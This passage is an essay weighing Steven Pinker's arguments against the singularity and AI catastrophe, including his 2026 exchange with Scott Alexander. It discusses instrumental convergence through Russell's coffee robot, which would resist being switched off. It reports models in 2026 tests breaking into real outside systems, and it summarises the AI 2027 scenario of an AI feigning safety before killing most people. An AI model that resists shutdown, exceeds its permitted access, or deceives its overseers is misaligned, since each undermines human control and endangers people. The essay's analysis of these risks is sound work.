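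These advances took more than computing power. Developers also collected far more data, trained models on human feedback, taught them to reason step by step and organized them into teams of agents. Pinker's sentence is true if it means that processing power alone is not enough. But it has failed badly as a reason to expect little from faster computers, because many of the new methods worked only once computers were powerful enough to run them.

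### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several technology leaders now say the singularity, which Pinker saw no reason to believe in, has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made a similar claim that month. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

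Altman, Musk, Clark and Hassabis help run companies that develop AI, so they have an interest in making it sound momentous. They also seem to mean something milder than Good did. Altman described "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's smooth curve than to a sudden explosion. If a singularity is a period of very rapid change driven by AI, Pinker's forecast of "Never, ever" already looks wrong. If it requires machines that improve themselves until human intelligence is far behind, the events of 2026 have made his forecast much harder to defend but have not refuted it. Vinge's version is the hardest to test, because people would have to discover that they could no longer predict what comes next.

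## From doubting the singularity to doubting AI catastrophe

A person can doubt the singularity and still fear AI, and Kurzweil expects a singularity and looks forward to it. To move from doubting the singularity to doubting an AI catastrophe, Pinker needed further arguments about what goals AI systems would have and how their builders would behave.

Pinker made most of his arguments against fears of AI catastrophe between 2015 and 2019. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), a short essay for Edge, he called the fear of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy". He then wrote several pages about AI in the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book about human progress. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his 2019 essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, repeated much of that chapter and added an argument about laws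 and institutions.

### The wish to dominate

Pinker first addresses the fear that very intelligent machines would treat people the way people have treated less intelligent animals. He thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation. Being good at reaching goals does not supply the goals. Human beings combine reasoning with a drive to beat rivals and pile up resources because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them both. Engineers design machines, so a machine need not have that drive. It could be like the shmoos, creatures in an old American comic strip who use their intelligence to barbecue themselves for people to eat. In the excerpt in Popular Science, he compares the fear of domination to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

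The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals give a capable system the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no ambition or fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Money, energy and computing power are likewise useful for almost any goal. A machine might therefore seek power even if Pinker is right that intelligence brings no lust for it.

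Pinker came close to this point in 2015, when he imagined an AI so good at one of its goals, "like commandeering energy", that it would disregard human safety. But he treated energy as a goal a programmer had given the system, whereas Russell's worry is that a system would seek energy as a means to whatever other goal it had. Pinker also asked why an AI would ever disable its safeguards, and the coffee robot example offers one answer.

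In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the 2022 debate, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader who counted two of Pinker's books among their favorites was "surprised and saddened" that he had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. The reader was also disappointed that he hadn't mentioned corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

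Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to seek power, but doesn't prove that it will. A system with a small task and a short deadline gains little from taking over a power station, and one that also has the goal of obeying people has a reason not to. So Pinker's shmoos are possible. But intelligence doesn't make a machine kind any more than it makes it cruel, so engineers would have to build a shmoo on purpose and then check that they had succeeded.

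### Paperclips and good sense

Pinker's second target is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else to do so. He lists several similar scenarios, in which an AI controlling the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to maximise happiness puts everybody on a dopamine drip or fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

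He calls these stories self-refuting because they assume that people would be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains but would still make an elementary mistake about what its owners meant. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces a passage in which he says that a system obsessed with one goal and oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would "invent and empower" it.

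Pinker has turned out to be largely right about machines misunderstanding instructions. He joked that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it, and today's language models usually grasp what people mean. But a system can understand a wish without sharing it, as a con man understands his victim. Pinker answers that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his first argument, in which intelligence doesn't supply the goals. A machine could weigh its goals perfectly and still ignore human safety if safety was not one of them, or if its training had given safety too little weight.

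### Safeguards

Pinker's remaining claim is that nobody would put such a machine in charge. In 2015 he called it "bizarre" to think that roboticists would not build in protections as they went along, using the common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. In support, he pointed out in the 2019 essay that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and the machines. He responded "Don't build one" to the prospect of an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody could switch off.

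The safety record is impressive, but it began with what Pinker calls "shocking rates of mutilation and death". Manufacturers could learn from those accidents because each one hurt a few people and left everyone else free to improve the next model. An accident that ended humanity's control of its future would leave nobody able to do that. Pinker answers that small failures will come first and give people time to react. In 2015 he explained that he expected this because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been".

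Pinker's doubt about the singularity bears on his doubt about AI catastrophe because his safeguards need time to work. Engineers can correct AI at every step if it improves slowly, but if it improves quickly, they may have to rely on tests of one system while they are already building the next. AI has improved much faster since 2015 than Pinker expected.

He also misjudged the incentives. In 2015 he thought there would probably never be enough sustained economic motivation to build a machine that matched the human mind. In 2018 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence, although DeepMind and OpenAI had both already made it their goal. "Don't build one" is sound advice to a single careful engineer, but companies that each expect a rival to go ahead find it harder to follow.

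In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had acted recklessly in cybersecurity tests, breaking into real outside systems while discounting evidence that they were real. The models were pursuing their assigned tasks and not trying to rule anybody, which fits Pinker's view of motives quite well. The incident fits his view of safeguards less well, because a leading developer failed to contain its own tests. He could fairly reply that the company found the problem, published it and can now fix it, and that table saws became safer in the same way.

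### Russell's bridges

Pinker closed his case for safeguards in 2018 with Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but simply about building bridges. Likewise, Pinker wrote, AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI. Russell is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control, though a reader of this passage would take him for Pinker's ally. He was urging his colleagues to make safety part of the job, not reporting that they had done so.

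Pinker and Russell discussed their disagreement in June 2020 on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, one of the organizations that Pinker's book had described as looking for new existential threats with money from "techno-philanthropists". They spent about forty minutes on whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Earlier, they discussed the assumption that an agent's objectives are fixed, which Russell thinks is where the danger starts. In his book *Human Compatible* he proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. Pinker expects ordinary engineering to produce well-behaved machines, while Russell thinks engineers first have to change what they are trying to build.

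### The harm in predicting doom

Pinker also argues that warnings of catastrophe are themselves harmful. In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he complained that the list of existential menaces had "ballooned" to include robots that enslave people and teenagers who brew genocidal viruses. In the book, he worried that people who constantly hear about doom will give up. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, which found that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

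The survey shows that pessimism and resignation go together, but it doesn't show that warnings cause either. People who already feel helpless may be more willing to believe that the end is near. *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter*, a long reply on the forum LessWrong, also disputed Pinker's statement that few writers on technological risk give much thought to the psychological effects of warnings. Its author had tried to give readers a reason for hope by stressing how valuable the long-term future could be. He favored what the economist Paul Romer calls "conditional optimism", the belief that things can go well if people do the necessary work.

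Pinker gave a more concrete example in *Possible Minds*. He wrote that panic about suitcase nuclear bombs and home-made bioweapons pushes governments to prove they are doing something, so security agencies collect telephone records on a huge scale without making anyone safer. This harm is real, and a warning about AI could cause similar harm. Whether the warning is still justified depends on how likely the danger is.

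In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) made the same objection to Pinker's complaint that AI safety diverts resources from more pressing problems. The complaint assumes that the risk from AI is not serious, which is the point in dispute. Freitas-Groff thought the probability of disaster was small but large enough to justify at least a modest effort, despite past false alarms.

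Pinker wrote in 2015 that runaway AI was closer to the Y2K bug, one of his examples of a false alarm, than to the Manhattan Project. The Y2K bug, a flaw in how old software stored dates, caused little trouble on 1 January 2000. But programmers had spent years repairing it after people warned them, and it remains hard to say how much trouble their work prevented.

### The chapter's critics

Readers who liked *Enlightenment Now* as a whole were often the most disappointed by its treatment of existential threats. Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, was full of praise and joked that the worst factual error he had found was the misspelling of his name in the preface. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum shared a much more hostile response, *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, which accused Pinker of attacking "unserious or non-existent positions"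 while ignoring or misrepresenting the best ones. One commenter agreed that the chapter was "an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book" but wanted a shorter, calmer reply that might persuade Pinker.

The accusation is partly fair. Pinker answers the fears that robots will crave power and that AI systems will take orders literally, both of which readers knew from newspapers and films. He does not answer instrumental convergence, which worried many of the researchers. But the paperclip and smiley-face examples came from those researchers, so they had little reason to object when a critic took the examples at face value.

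The dispute turned personal in January 2019. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile Torres, wrote in Salon that the book was full of "misleading claims and false assertions", and urged readers to check its sentences and citations for errors, some of them "perhaps intentionally concealed". The biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's response on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), and suggested that Torres had a grudge against the New Atheists. The line about bridges shows that at least one quotation in the chapter misleads readers about the speaker's position. That is a reason to check Pinker's quotations, but not evidence that he concealed anything.

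### The exchange with Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, angry about some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote. He accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because they lead "unconventional lifestyles".

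Pinker declined six days later in his open letter in the online magazine Quillette, under the subheading "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." He compared himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. He argued that debates with an audience vote reward quick put-downs and are no way to find the truth. He apologized for any offense and said he admired Alexander and had never criticized him by name. But he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses our bodies as raw material.

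Pinker reasonably asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person, but he has not always kept the two apart himself. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that the community worried about AI had "a bad epistemic habit", shared by parts of the effective altruism movement. He mocked that movement for going from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers". His 2015 remark that fears of AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines was also partly about the people who have those fears.

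Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He imagined reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. He then went through the four arguments he had found in the open letter, starting with whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing.

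Pinker used "Really? Really?" as the first heading of the long essay he published on 23 November. He opened the essay with the grimmer of two endings in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved the problem of controlling it. It provides cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

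Pinker quoted *AI 2027* because he finds it absurd, but the scenario includes answers to two of his older arguments. In 2018 he had written that without human cooperation a hostile AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". In *AI 2027* people cooperate gladly, because the AI is making them rich. He had also relied on testing, but in *AI 2027* the AI appears safe for as long as it needs to. This makes the scenario harder to dismiss than the paperclip scenario, though it still has many steps, and each of them could fail.

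Pinker also noted that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year the authors considered most likely when they published, although their median estimates were somewhat later. His remark makes the forecast look closer to failure than it is. The killing in the passage he quotes happens in 2030, so 2027 must be the date for the advanced AI, not the end of the world.

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins's scorecard of the exchange, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Pinker called such numbers "moods with decimal points". He has a point, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. But calling a scenario preposterous also means giving it a very low probability, and Pinker has no better data for that estimate than Alexander has for his.

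Robbins also identified a disagreement about AI's dependence on people. Pinker is reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people themselves to hand over control of both. This may be the most useful part of the dispute because it concerns the behavior of companies and governments, which anyone can observe.

On 27 November Pinker continued his argument on the podcast of Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced the episode by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from.

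Neither Pinker nor Alexander traced the argument back to 2008. Alexander began Pinker's record of AI forecasts in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and Pinker dated his scepticism about doom scenarios to his 2018 book. Both dates are too late, since Pinker had already made most of the argument in Edge in 2015.

### From 2008 to 2026

The 2015 essay also combines Pinker's old argument with his new ones. It repeats the examples of nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities, and adds Mars colonies, designer babies and "warehouses of zombies" that provide spare organs. This time Pinker admitted that experts have also "comically dismissed" advances that soon arrived. He still distrusted the imagination, and wrote that disaster scenarios are "cheap to play out" there. His arguments about motives, safeguards and the harm done by prophecy were added after 2008, and they don't follow from the failure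 of earlier predictions such as jet packs.

He became less absolute in other ways. He wrote in 2015 that a machine could in principle "duplicate and exceed the powers of the human mind", something he had neither granted nor denied on the questionnaire. In 2008 he had said that nobody would ever know whether a machine has first-person experience, but in 2015 he said that if a robot, unprompted, asked why it had subjective experiences, he would take the idea seriously.

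Pinker's answer on the singularity had been "Never, ever", but in 2018 he wrote that nobody can promise that a cataclysm will never happen, and that he wasn't promising it either. The AI problem he took most seriously then was job loss, which he expected to be gradual. By November 2026, according to Robbins, he and Alexander agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it, although Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research into controlling them fails. Pinker's list of safeguards now includes making companies pay for the harm their systems cause.
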